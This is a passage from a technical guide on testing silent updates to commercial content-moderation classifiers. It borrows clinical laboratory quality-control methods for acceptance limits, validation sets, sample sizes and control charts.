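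The standard's record-keeping rules are easier to apply to classifiers. NATA lists a requirement that laboratories keep accepted reagents apart from those not yet inspected, and record each lot's number, dates of first use and withdrawal, and the evidence for accepting it. A deployer can keep the same records for classifier versions. Laboratories should also avoid changing control materials on the day they change reagents, because they could not tell which change had affected the results. For the same reason, the forum should not rewrite its text-preparation code in the week it moves to a new classifier.

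### Why laboratories set limits first

A laboratory that rejects a lot may have no other in stock and may have to send its samples elsewhere, so after a bad result it is under pressure to decide that the difference is acceptable. Fixing the acceptance limit beforehand removes that pressure, provided that nobody changes the limit afterwards. A laboratory that suspects a false alarm can repeat the test with more samples, but it should keep the same limit.

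The limit should be based on how a wrong result would affect a patient. At SA Pathology, South Australia's public pathology service, new lots of a test for prostate-specific antigen passed the routine check even though they gave slightly high results. The error was trivial for most patients, but the level should be close to zero after surgery to remove the prostate, so a small false reading can look like returning cancer. Laboratories that lack evidence about outcomes often base the limit on the natural variation within healthy people or the performance that good methods achieve. Some use figures with no justification.

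If an acceptance limit is too loose, the laboratory will accept bad lots and send out wrong results, but if it is too strict, the laboratory will reject good lots and disrupt its service needlessly. Chishti and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for language models. They propose that deployers write measurable requirements, group their tests by type of risk, and use a "compatibility gate" to block any update that falls short in any group. They tried this on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, setting the limits by intuition, and acknowledge that nobody yet has a principled way to choose them. The gate also works only if the deployer can refuse an update. A deployer using an alias can't, so a failed test can only prompt it to switch to something else.

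### From tolerable harm to an acceptance limit

For safety classifiers, the most defensible starting point is the number of harmful messages that reach users. For example, a large product might receive 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are seriously harmful. A classifier with 95 percent recall misses 50 of them, and one with 90 percent recall misses 100, so a five-point drop in recall doubles the number that reach users.

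Suppose user reports lead moderators to 80 percent of missed messages within an hour. The company decides that it can tolerate at most 14 harmful messages a day that stay up longer than that. Since one missed message in five stays up, it can tolerate 70 misses, and the lowest acceptable recall follows:

lowest acceptable recall = 1 − (tolerable misses ÷ harmful messages) = 1 − (70 ÷ 1,000) = 93 percent

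The company also needs a limit on false positives, because a provider can raise recall by flagging more messages, harmless ones included. Of the million messages, 999,000 are harmless. If the false-positive rate rises from 1 to 1.5 percent, the number wrongly blocked rises from 9,990 to 14,985 a day. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each of the roughly 5,000 extra messages, that adds about 42 hours of work a day. A company that can pay for only half of that should set its limit at 1.25 percent. The new classifier has to meet both limits at the same threshold.

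| | Current version | Acceptance limit | Daily effect at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | At least 93% | 70 harmful messages missed, up from 50 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | At most 1.25% | About 2,500 more harmless messages blocked |

These limits depend on the estimates used to set them. If the number of harmful messages grows to 1,400 a day, a classifier with 93 percent recall will miss 98 of them, and the company would need 95 percent recall to keep the number missed at 70. The figure of 1,000 is hard to establish because the log includes only the messages that the classifier caught. About one unflagged message in 20,000 is harmful here, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would probably contain at most one harmful message. The limits also need a margin for chance, because the company will have to test the classifier on a sample.

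An update can meet an overall limit and still fail in one category. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 harmful messages contain self-harm instructions, and an update cuts recall on those from 95 to 70 percent while raising it on the other 900 to 96.7 percent. Overall recall is 94 percent, so the update passes, but the product now misses 30 sets of self-harm instructions a day instead of 5. The company should set a separate floor for each category in which a miss could lead to a death, even if it can set only a few.

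It should also keep the same recall floor after each update. If each update could instead lower recall by up to two points, three updates could take it from 95 to 89 percent and all pass. Laboratories have made this mistake. In one, results of a test for insulin-like growth factor 1, a hormone involved in growth, rose over several years as small differences between lots added up. The laboratory learned of it from doctors whose patients' results did not fit their symptoms.

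With an explicit limit, the company can also weigh the two errors it could make. Accepting a classifier with 90 percent recall adds 50 misses a day, or 1,500 over 30 days. Rejecting one with 97 percent recall gives up 20 additional catches a day, or 600 over 30 days. The first error is worse here, but the second is large enough that keeping the old version whenever there is doubt is not a safe rule.

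### Decide what will prompt a retest

Software teams usually retest when they change their own code. Zhou points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (2026) that this habit misses a provider's updates, so a deployer needs other triggers. US laboratories, for example, recheck calibration after a complete change of reagents, the replacement of critical parts or an unexplained shift in control results, and at least every six months.

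| Trigger | Response to agree in advance |
|---|---|
| The provider announces a new model or a retirement date | Full test before switching |
| The returned model name changes unexpectedly | Full test at once |
| Stored messages score outside their usual range | Repeat the run, then do a full test if the shift persists |
| The provider revises a category definition | Compare it with the deployer's own definition and retest that category |
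| The deployer changes a threshold, its text preparation or its region | Retest the uses on its list that this affects |
| A new language or group of users arrives | Collect and label their messages, then test on those |
| Six months pass with none of these | Retest on stored and recent messages |

Bradley's *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs*, a trade article written partly with AI, recommends a note in the records, a focused check, or full revalidation, depending on how much the model's behaviour has changed and what is at stake, not on how large the technical change looks. That is sensible, but after a silent update the deployer doesn't know how much the behaviour has changed until it measures the difference. Bradley also recommends recording a written reason whenever a team decides not to retest, and giving that decision to quality staff instead of the engineers who found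 the change. A small company without quality staff can at least choose someone who isn't waiting to ship the new version.

### What to ask of the provider

Bradley advises regulated laboratories to put notice of updates into their contracts, and to check from time to time that the supplier keeps to the terms. A deployer of a safety classifier could ask for the following:

- An exact version identifier in every response, which changes whenever the weights, hidden cutoffs or preprocessing change. This is the cheapest item for a provider to supply and probably the most useful.
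- Advance notice of planned changes, including those to what an alias points to. For urgent fixes, the deployer could accept notice within, say, 24 hours afterwards.
- An overlap period in which both versions are available. If a deployer needs two weeks to collect and label messages, one to run the comparison and one in reserve, it should ask for at least four.
- Release notes by category and language, with recall and false-positive rates at stated thresholds.
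- A way to return to the previous version if the new one fails.

Many deployers will get little of this. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, so a small customer has little to bargain with, and Facchini found no stability guarantee in any of the public contracts he examined. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models before they migrate, and says some may be able to keep using a retired model by arranging dedicated capacity. Deployers could ask whether that offer extends to moderation models.

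### Change control plans and the EU AI Act

Medical device regulators have a more formal arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer tells the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance which changes it expects to make to a device that uses AI, and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Bradley dates the final guidance to December 2024 and suggests laboratories borrow the idea for their own AI tools.

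The plan works because the company that writes it also controls the changes, and a regulator can hold the company to it. A deployer has neither advantage. It can decide beforehand how to test a retrained model or a new category, but it cannot limit the provider to those kinds of change. A plan published by the provider would be more useful, because every customer would know which changes to expect and what evidence would come with them.

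The EU's AI Act comes closer to imposing a duty on suppliers, though it covers few safety classifiers. When one company supplies a component or service for another's high-risk AI system, Article 25(4) requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the system's maker needs to comply with the Act. The Act calls the maker the "provider" and the company running the classifier a third-party supplier. Article 25(4) sets no notice period for updates, but the maker would struggle to keep its accuracy and risk records current without knowing about them, so it has good grounds to ask for notice in the agreement.

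Most content moderation falls outside this duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that prioritise emergency calls and several that affect education or employment, but not filtering forum posts. The version adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. A company that wants to rely on Article 25 should therefore check the date in the current consolidated text.

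Article 53 may give more help to a deployer that uses a general language model as its classifier. Since August 2025, it has required makers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on them. It does not require them to give advance warning of each change, and it probably would not cover a dedicated moderation model.

### Why providers do not announce everything

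Providers have some good reasons for updating classifiers without notice, although OpenAI's guide doesn't give any. The first is that they can respond to abuse quickly. If a new form of abuse is spreading, a provider that waited 30 days to update its classifier would leave every customer exposed in the meantime. OpenAI's retirement policy allows shorter notice when safety requires it, and the same reasoning applies more strongly to a fix.

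Detailed notes could also help attackers. If a provider announces that its classifier now recognises a certain code word for drugs, dealers learn to stop using it. If some customers have pinned the old version, dealers also learn which products are still vulnerable. A provider that adjusts its system every few days might also send so many notices that customers stop reading them.

None of this justifies withholding the version identifier. An attacker learns from it only that something has changed, which anyone can find out by sending the same text twice, and publishing it doesn't delay an urgent fix. Software companies often release a numbered security update first and publish the technical details once most users have installed it. A classifier provider could similarly change the identifier immediately, report the effect on each category within days, and keep the examples that prompted the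 update private.

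## Build the control set and the validation set

A deployer needs a small, fixed control set to send to the classifier often, so that changes are noticed. The deployer also needs a larger, labeled validation set to check whether a changed classifier still catches enough harm. Both sets can mislead if an update affects how the classifier handles the test items differently from how it handles users' messages. Laboratories have measured how often this problem affects their own control materials.

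### Steady controls and shifting patients

The accidental lot change of November 2017 is an extreme case. The test measures creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. According to *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift*, the daily patient median had stayed between 61 and 70 micromoles per litre for a month. On the day of the switch, the median for 360 patients was 102. Yet results for the two control materials differed between the lots by only 0.3 and 1.0 percent. Staff caught the error before any reports went out and reran all 360 samples with the old lot.

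They also measured 20 patients' samples with both lots. The new lot gave higher results for 19 of them, and for ten the difference exceeded the permitted 12 percent. The errors were largest at low concentrations, where one result rose from 52 to 121, but the lower of the two controls was at 135, so neither control covered that range. The control material also lacked commutability, meaning it did not react to the new lot as patients' blood did. Two patients' readings of 132 and 134, almost the same as the control's, rose by 80 and 6 percent, while the control's fell slightly.

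Patient samples can also mislead if the laboratory picks them badly. Its normal procedure, which the technician had skipped, is to run five patient samples with both lots and accept the new lot if at least four agree within the limit. If the staff had drawn five at random from those 20, they would have accepted this lot about 15 percent of the time. If all five had come from the nine patients with readings above 150, they would have accepted it every time, because the lots differed by more than the limit for only one of those nine.

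Mismatches this large are probably rare. *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change* followed 60 lot changes at a medical college in Pune, India, and found that patient samples and controls shifted by significantly different amounts in 10 of them (16.7 percent). With ten patient samples and two controls per change, the test could reach significance only if both controls moved further up, or further down, than every patient sample. Chance would produce that in about two of 60 changes, so most of the ten mismatches were probably real, and the test would have missed milder ones. But almost none of the results moved beyond the laboratory's acceptable limits.

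A larger study, *Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots* (2010), found mismatches more often. It covered 661 lot changes and 82 substances, and controls shifted differently from patient samples in 40.9 percent of 1,483 comparisons. Some of these differences may have been too small to matter to a patient. But even when a control shifted by less than one standard deviation, its shift differed significantly from that of the patient samples 37.7 percent of the time, so a steady control is weak evidence that patients' results are steady.

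One cause is the manufacturing process. *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* explains that manufacturers pool, spike, stabilise or freeze-dry patient specimens, which can make a test react differently. The test itself can also be the cause. In *Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)*, Wise, Cavalier and colleagues (2025) sent six vitamin D materials and samples from 50 donors to laboratories using 26 different tests. One material was rich in vitamin D2, the form in some supplements. Of the 17 tests that rely on binding to the vitamin, seven responded differently to this material than to the donors' samples, three responded the same way, and the results for the other seven were inconclusive. Wise and colleagues mostly blame the tests, several of which underestimate D2. So whether a material is a good substitute for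 patient samples can depend on the test.

### Do benchmark items move as a deployer's traffic does?

Public benchmarks provide free, labeled test items, but an update may change the classifier's results on those items differently from its results on the deployer's own traffic. Researchers often write or select benchmark items to probe a particular weakness, and a provider may have trained its classifier on them or tuned it to do well on them.

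*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries from four datasets. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They missed coded hate that avoids such words, and wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech. If a provider corrects this reliance on group words, scores will change a lot on a benchmark full of them. Scores on a self-harm forum may hardly change, or may change for a reason the benchmark cannot show.

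A deployer can test this in much the same way as Wise and colleagues tested their materials. It needs a known version change, for example when a provider releases a successor while the pinned version still works. It then takes these steps:

1. Score a few hundred benchmark items and a few hundred sampled messages with both versions.
2. Group the items by their old score, since an item at 0.98 has little room to rise.
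3. Within each group, subtract the average shift of the messages from that of the benchmark items.
4. Compare the difference, with its margin of error, with a limit fixed beforehand.

Suppose 200 benchmark items and 200 forum messages all scored between 0.40 and 0.60 on the old version. On the new version, the benchmark scores fall by 0.01 on average and the forum scores by 0.08. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference of 0.07 has a 95 percent margin of about 0.03, giving a range from 0.04 to 0.10. If the deployer's limit for this difference is 0.03, the whole range is too large, so the benchmark is a poor stand-in for this forum. A difference of 0.04 would have been inconclusive, so the deployer would have needed more items. The deployer should also compare the share of items that cross its threshold in each set, because rises and falls can cancel out in an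 average.

The result may not hold for every score range or later update. In *Different Analytical Modes on Automatic Hematology Analyzers for Testing Quality Control Materials*, one commercial blood control behaved like patient samples at low and medium white-cell counts but not at a high count.

A benchmark that doesn't behave like real traffic can still be useful in the control set. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* (Giannoli, Albarede et al., 2021) accepts controls that lack commutability, meaning they don't behave like patient samples, if they are more sensitive to faults than patient samples are. The control set's results only have to shift when the classifier changes. Most of the validation set should come from the deployer's own traffic, because it has to show how the change affects users.

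### What goes into each set

Giannoli and colleagues recommend some controls close to the levels at which doctors make decisions and others that cover the normal and abnormal ranges. For a classifier, this means many items near the threshold and some far from it. The table gives an example plan for the forum, covering self-harm in one language.

| Kind of item | Example | Control set | Validation set |
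|---|---|---|---|
| Clear harm | A plain statement of intent to self-harm | 20 | 150 |
| Harm near the threshold | A hint, like the message that scored 0.46 | 60 | 150 |
| Past incidents | A post that moderators removed after a complaint | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless text that resembles harm | A memoir of recovery, or "this exam is killing me" | 60 | 400 |
| Clearly harmless text | A question about changing a password | 40 | 0 |
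| Random recent messages | Whatever users wrote that month | 0 | 8,000 |

Other categories and languages need their own harmful items and their own lookalikes. Translating the English items works poorly because translated text tends to lack the slang and spelling mistakes of real messages.

Harmful items are the hardest to collect without bias. If the forum takes them all from messages that the current classifier flagged, that classifier has 100 percent recall on them, and a new version can't score higher even if it catches harmful messages that the current one misses. Past incidents have the opposite bias if the current classifier missed them all. The forum should therefore leave past incidents out of its recall figure and keep them as a separate list of mistakes it doesn't want to repeat.

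The forum can find harmful messages that the classifier missed by using user reports and reading samples of messages that scored below the threshold. Suppose 2,000 messages score between 0.20 and 0.40, and staff find 25 harmful ones in a random sample of 500. That suggests there are about 100 in the whole range, so each one found should count as four when the forum calculates recall.

Weights also matter because the set contains so many difficult items. Suppose the classifier catches 99 percent of clear harms and 75 percent of those near the threshold. On a set with equal numbers of each, its recall is 87 percent. If nine in ten harmful messages on the forum are clear ones, its recall there is 96.6 percent. The lower figure is correct for the set, but the forum cannot compare it with an acceptance limit based on real traffic.

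### Labels by several people

Only the validation items need labels, because the deployer checks control items only for changes in score. Labellers should work from the deployer's written definition without seeing the classifier's scores, which could sway them.

Adding labellers reduces the number of wrong labels, up to a point. If each labeller is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97.2 percent of the time and a majority of five 99.1 percent. In practice, labellers make some of the same mistakes. Three who all misread the same teenage slang will agree on the wrong answer, so at least one of them should know the community. Even a few wrong labels matter, because a new version that classifies a mislabelled item correctly appears to have made a mistake. This would look like a negative flip, an item that the old version classified correctly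 and the new one gets wrong.

Laboratories face a similar question with reference materials, which are samples with an assigned value used to check a method. A certified material's certificate must state the value, its uncertainty and its traceability, a documented chain of comparisons back to an accepted reference. This works for the concentration of glucose in a sample, but less well for a property with no numerical value, such as a plant's species. ISO 33406, *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024), offers guidance on such properties, including yes/no ones. A producer can assign the value from the material's origin, from measurements or from a combination of methods. The producer should state how confident it is in the value, document any comparisons it relied on, and assess whether the material is uniform, stable and commutable.

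An item's label can become outdated even though its text doesn't change. If the forum decides that memoirs of recovery are acceptable, every label on a memoir needs to be checked again. Each item should therefore have a short record of its source, the version of the definition that the labellers used, the date and how they voted.

The share of votes is a simple way to express confidence in a label. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving a probability for each possible category instead of a single answer. The proposal is for classifier outputs, but it suits labels too. If four of five people call a message harmful, the forum can record 0.8. Five votes give only a rough estimate, however. Even a unanimous vote is compatible with as few as about 55 percent of all qualified labellers agreeing.

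Some deployers grade severity, say from 0 to 6, instead of labelling items harmful or harmless. ISO warns that such scales rank items but don't measure the distance between grades, so stage IV cancer is not twice as bad as stage II. An average severity can therefore mislead, and counting the items in each grade is safer.

The forum should keep disputed items because they are probably concentrated near the threshold, where an update is most likely to change the outcome. Deleting them would make any classifier look better than it is. The forum could send them to a senior moderator for a decision and report recall both with and without them. If a new version passes only without the disputed items, the result depends on what counts as harm, and the people responsible for the policy should settle that before anyone blames the classifier.

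Language models can label far more items than people can, but a model hosted by another company can change just as the classifier can. Suppose such a model labels 200 of 1,000 messages as harmful, and the classifier catches 190 of them, for a recall of 95 percent. The model then becomes stricter and labels 210 as harmful. The unchanged classifier catches 191 of these, so its recall appears to have fallen to 91 percent. Facchini's results with GPT-4.1 suggest that pinning a model's name does not guarantee that its behavior will stay the same. The deployer should save the labels rather than regenerate them for each test. Before using the model on new items, it should also have the model relabel a few hundred items that already have agreed human labels. A model that the deployer hosts and keeps frozen avoids the problem, though it may understand new slang less well each year.

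### Private, unlawful and exposed items

The best test items are often the most sensitive messages on the product. EU law gives extra protection to data about a person's health, which could include a post about self-harm. The forum needs a legal basis for keeping such posts and repeatedly sending them to the provider, and it has to be able to remove one if its author asks. A reserve of similar items makes removed posts easier to replace.

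Removing names and places protects users, but it can also change a message's score. Suppose the message that scored 0.46 scores only 0.41 when the name of the user's school is replaced with a blank. A made-up school name may bring the score back to 0.46. The forum should score both the original and the edited version before deleting the original. If no edit preserves the score, it should look for another message.

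Neither set can include images of child sexual abuse. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, and wanting to test a classifier is no general defence. A deployer that comes across such images should report them and then keep or delete them as the law requires, but never collect them for tests. It has to depend on others for this category, for example by asking the provider for recall figures from tests run with a body that may lawfully hold the images. Tests on legal substitutes, such as adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children, can reveal some faults but cannot measure recall. The deployer should record that it has no recall figure of its own for this category, so that nobody later assumes a passed test covers it.

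Lawful items can stop being useful if the provider trains on them, because the next version may then score better on them than on real traffic. The deployer should check how the provider's terms allow submitted content to be used, and opt out of training where it can. It should also keep the items out of public code repositories and support tickets. The control set is more exposed than the validation set because the deployer sends it so often. The two sets should therefore have no items in common.

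A sealed reserve gives some protection if those measures fail. The forum could set aside 200 harmful items that it has never sent to the provider. If a new version catches 98 percent of the items the forum has sent before but only 90 percent of similar reserve items, the provider may have trained it on the earlier items. The forum can use each reserve item this way only once. Deployers that pool test items, as in proficiency testing, take a greater risk because any one of them could expose the items for all.

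### How many harmful items are enough

The number of harmful items needed depends on what the test has to show. In the categories with the most serious consequences, a deployer may want to know that the classifier misses almost nothing. If the true miss rate is 1 percent, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 harmful items is 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent. So if a classifier catches all 300, its miss rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Requiring zero misses is demanding, because a classifier that misses only 0.5 percent of harmful items would still fail 78 percent of the time.

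More often, the deployer wants to know whether an update has made the classifier worse. Suppose recall falls from 95 to 90 percent. The deployer accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall. If it tests each version on a separate sample, the number of harmful items per version is

n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² ÷ (p − q)²

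where p and q are the two recalls, 0.95 and 0.90, and m is their average, 0.925. The figures 1.96 and 0.842 come from the chosen risk and power. The answer is about 435 items per version, or 870 in all.

The deployer can do better by having both versions score the same items. Most items get the same result from both, so only those that flip matter, and a paired significance test looks only at these. If w is the share that flip for the worse and b the share that flip for the better, the number of items is

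n = (1.96 × √(w + b) + 0.842 × √(w + b − (w − b)²))² ÷ (w − b)²

If 6 percent of items flip for the worse and 1 percent flip for the better, recall again falls by five points, but about 217 items are enough. The deployer would expect about 13 of them to flip for the worse and two for the better.

The saving in items depends on the two versions making mostly the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, 9.5 percent of items would go from right to wrong and 4.5 percent from wrong to right, and the deployer would need about 437 items. A new model may come closer to that case than a retrained one, so 217 is the minimum to plan for, and 300 or more would be safer. Saved results from the old version will work as well as a fresh run.

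Showing that a classifier meets an acceptance limit takes more items. The product described earlier, with a million messages a day, has a floor of 93 percent.

| Question, for one category | Harmful items needed |
|---|---|
| Is the miss rate below about 1%? | 300, with no misses |
| Has recall fallen from 95% to 90%, using separate samples? | About 435 per version |
| The same, using the same items, with 6% flipping for the worse and 1% for the better? | About 217 |
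| Is recall above 93%, if it is really 97%? | About 200 |
| Is recall above 93%, if it is really 95%? | About 910 |

The last two rows also assume 80 percent power, with a 5 percent risk of passing a classifier whose recall is exactly 93 percent. Showing that a classifier clears the floor takes more than four times as many items when its recall is two points above the floor as when it is four points above. A company that can't label 910 items per category will sometimes be unable to show that an acceptable classifier clears the floor, and it should decide in advance what to do in that case.

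These numbers apply to each category for which the deployer wants an answer, not to the set as a whole. In the earlier example of an update that hid a failure, recall on self-harm instructions fell from 95 to 70 percent while overall recall fell by only one point. A set of 217 harmful items in natural proportions would contain about 22 items with self-harm instructions. Expected misses among those 22 rise from about one to between six and seven, which is easy to see if someone checks that category separately. Across the whole set, expected misses rise only from 11 to 13, which could easily be chance. Even within the category, 22 items are too few to reveal a fall from 95 to 90 percent, because that adds only about one expected miss.

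Full coverage of 13 categories in three languages, with 217 items per category in each language, requires 8,463 harmful items. If three people each spend 20 seconds per item, labelling takes about 141 hours in total, and finding enough examples of a rare harm may take much longer. Most deployers will have to limit full sets to the few categories that have their own recall floor, and combine the others.

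Validation requires many more harmless items than harmful ones, but they take less work to label. Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 1 to 1.5 percent with separate samples takes about 7,750 harmless items per version, which is why the plan for the forum includes 8,000 random messages. Where only about one unflagged message in 20,000 is harmful, as on the large product, staff can safely treat unflagged messages as harmless for this purpose and read only those that either version flags, probably fewer than 200.

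### Refresh the sets without losing the comparison

Users' language changes, so a fixed set gradually becomes less like the traffic. But if the deployer replaces all the items at once, it cannot tell whether a change in recall comes from the new items or from a new classifier.

Laboratories have this problem whenever they start a new batch of control material. Giannoli and colleagues recommend running it alongside the current batch to establish the new batch's expected values. For a batch that will last a long time, they suggest ten measurements over ten days. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator* advises producers replacing a batch of certified reference material to also include at least three patient samples, mainly to check that the old batch still behaves like patients' blood. *Quality assurance in human papillomavirus testing for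 primary cervical screening* suggests connecting a new lot of reagents with the previous one by testing it on pooled real samples that the laboratory has tested before.

The simplest arrangement for a deployer is to lock a core of items and rotate the rest. The forum might lock 200 of its 300 harmful items and replace 25 of the other 100 every three months with newly labelled messages. Before retiring the old 25, it should score them, the new 25 and the core on the same day. If the core's scores have moved, the classifier has changed, and the forum should investigate before replacing anything.

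Suppose the same version of the classifier catches 24 of the outgoing items and 22 of the new ones. The new items are a little harder, or the difference is chance. At the next update, the forum compares the updated classifier's result on the new items with 22, not 24. It should keep the retired items and their scores in case someone later questions an old decision.

The two parts also help distinguish a classifier change from input drift. A classifier change can lower recall on the core. Input drift leaves recall on the core unchanged but lowers it on the rotating items with each new group. With only 25 new items a quarter, that decline may take a year or more to show.

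The forum should eventually replace the core. After two years it may contain slang nobody uses, and the provider may have seen its items many times. The forum can then build a second core and run the two side by side through at least one known version change. If their results change in the same way, the new core can replace the old one. If they don't, the old core had probably stopped representing the forum's users, and the forum should recheck any recent update it accepted based on that core.

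## Detect a change with repeated fixed inputs

The simplest way to notice a silent update is to keep sending the provider the same texts and compare the scores. The forum sends its control set of 200 items through the same account, region and software that handle its users' messages. After completing the baseline runs, it resends the set on a schedule and compares each new score with that item's baseline.

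The schedule limits how quickly the forum can notice a change. OpenAI's fault in September 2023 lasted 20 hours by the shorter estimate. If a fault of that length affected every request, a daily check would have an 83 percent chance of running during it, and a check every six hours would be certain to catch it. Since OpenAI charges nothing for moderation requests, rate limits are more likely than cost to restrict the schedule. At 50 tokens an item, the full set of 200 items would use up a first-tier customer's allowance for one minute. The forum could instead run 20 items every hour and the full set once a night.

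### Measure ordinary variation first

Identical requests don't always get identical results, and some services vary much more than others. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that looks for fraud, bullying and other harms in text. Across three runs of the same 2,332 synthetic cases, all on one day and one release, the decision differed at least once for 74 cases (3.2 percent). The vendor engaged the company that paid for the study, but had no editorial control over the study.

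OpenAI's endpoint seems steadier. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of systems that screen text for language models, ran 1,400 prompts through it five times. The endpoint caught 74.1 percent of the 1,100 harmful prompts on average, with a run-to-run margin of 0.1 points, so the number caught typically varied by about one prompt. Results for individual prompts may have varied more, because a newly flagged prompt can offset one that is no longer flagged.

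Tuteliq's next release, a day later, shows why it helps to know the ordinary variation. The vendor kept the same model but changed the software that prepares its input and output. Tuzhykov sent the same requests as before for 443 cases. Between two runs on the old release, 3 cases gained a flag and 4 lost one. On the new release, 21 gained a flag and 3 lost one. If flips in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 3 would occur only about once in 3,600 tries. A deployer that knew only that 24 cases had flipped, and not how many flips to expect, could not have judged whether the release caused them.

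The deployer's own software can also cause false alarms. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with those from a run about six months earlier, and most of the larger differences came from changes in their own code and settings. The detection rate of ThinkGuard, a model they hosted themselves, rose by 9 points on one dataset because they had changed how their code read its answers. They think a vendor update is the most likely reason that Lakera Guard, a commercial service, wrongly flagged 20.3 percent of harmless prompts, up from 16.0 percent. The forum should therefore freeze the script that runs its control set.

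### Why scores reveal a change before flags

Suppose the forum's self-harm message has a baseline score of 0.460, with a standard deviation of 0.002 between runs. An update lowers the score to 0.430, which is 15 standard deviations below the baseline, so the forum can be nearly certain something has changed. But the score is still above the forum's threshold of 0.40, so the forum would see no difference if it recorded only its decisions.

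Factories have the same choice between measuring a part and recording whether it passed inspection. According to TIBCO's *Quality Control Introductory Overview*, charts of measurements are more sensitive and can warn of trouble before any part fails. Pass/fail charts are cheaper and easier for managers to understand. A classifier that returns scores already provides the measurements at no extra cost.

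*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to detect changes in a language model from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The method can detect a change as small as one step of additional training. But only 23 percent of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

Each item needs its own baseline because scores can move in opposite directions. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored old prompts with Perspective, the score for one that contained strong swearing rose from 0.11 to 0.89, while the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The average of the two scores changed by only 0.01.

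Scores near 0 or 1 are easier to compare as log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the score. A rise from 0.001 to 0.004 is small in raw score but as large in log-odds as a rise from 0.50 to 0.80. This comparison works only if the provider returns enough decimal places. Some classifiers return exactly the same score every time for the same input, which makes the standard deviation zero. Any difference is then evidence of a change, and the forum only has to decide how large a difference it can ignore.

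If a provider returns only flags, the forum can count how many differ from their usual value. Items far from the provider's hidden cutoff rarely flip, so the forum needs more items close to it. It can find some by editing a flagged text a few words at a time until the flag disappears, then keeping the last flagged version and the first unflagged one. Suppose an average of two flags in 200 flip between ordinary runs, independently of one another. Six or more would then flip in fewer than 2 percent of ordinary runs, so six flips would be a good reason to run the set again.

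### Control charts and the Westgard rules

Laboratories plot each control result on a Levey-Jennings chart, which has the date along the bottom and horizontal lines at the mean and at one, two and three standard deviations on either side. They then apply fixed rules to decide whether a result is too unusual to accept. *“Westgard Rules” and Multirules* defines the best-known rules as follows. The examples use the forum's message, with its mean of 0.460 and standard deviation of 0.002.

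| Rule | When to reject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1-3s | One result is more than 3 standard deviations from the mean | 0.467 |
| 2-2s | Two results in a row are more than 2 standard deviations away, on the same side | 0.465, then 0.465 |
| R-4s | In one run, one result is more than 2 above and another more than 2 below | 0.465 and 0.455 |
| 4-1s | Four in a row are more than 1 away, on the same side | Four results of 0.463 |
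| 10x | Ten in a row are on the same side of the mean | Ten results of 0.461 |

A single limit of two standard deviations causes too many false alarms, although it would be simpler. Westgard calculates that it rejects 9 percent of good runs when a laboratory measures two controls, and almost 18 percent when it measures four. A limit of three standard deviations rejects only about 1 percent but misses more real errors. In the original procedure, one result beyond two standard deviations is therefore only a warning to check the other rules. Westgard suggests aiming to detect 90 percent of medically important errors with at most 5 percent false rejections.

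Combining rules helps most with moderate shifts. If an update raises a score by two standard deviations, the 1-3s rule alone has a 29 percent chance of detecting the change within two daily checks. Adding the 2-2s rule raises the chance to 41 percent, and an unchanged score would break that rule only about once in 1,000 checks. The last two rules in the table can reveal smaller shifts, but a forum that checks once a day would need at least four and ten days, respectively, to apply them.

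All of these rules depend on the standard deviation, which laboratories often calculate over too long a period. Vandra (2026), in *Investigating the Variable Component of the Systematic Error, a Neglected Error Parameter*, noticed charts on which no result went beyond two standard deviations from the mean for a month. With 180 results a month, that should happen in about 0.02 percent of months if the standard deviation is correct, and in about 60 percent if the laboratory overestimates it by 50 percent. Vandra attributes this overestimate to calibrations and ageing reagents, which move the mean during the period and make the ordinary scatter look larger than it is.

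A silent update during the baseline period would also inflate the standard deviation and could hide a later change. If the forum's message scored around 0.460 for 15 days and around 0.452 for the next 15, the standard deviation for the month would be about 0.0045, not 0.002. A later fall of 0.010 would then be within the 3-standard-deviation limit. Vandra recommends basing day-to-day decisions on the scatter under constant conditions. But ten runs within one hour could underestimate a classifier's ordinary variation, because the provider may use different servers at busy times. The forum could run the set several times a day for a week and check for a jump between days before combining the results.

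### How false alarms add up

Even a good rule causes many false alarms if the forum applies it to many scores. Suppose it checks 20 independent, normally distributed category scores once a day. An unchanged score stays within two standard deviations 95.45 percent of the time, and within three 99.73 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the 20 breaks the limit on a given day is therefore:

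- with 2 standard deviations, 1 − 0.9545^20 = 61 percent
- with 3 standard deviations, 1 − 0.9973^20 = 5 percent.

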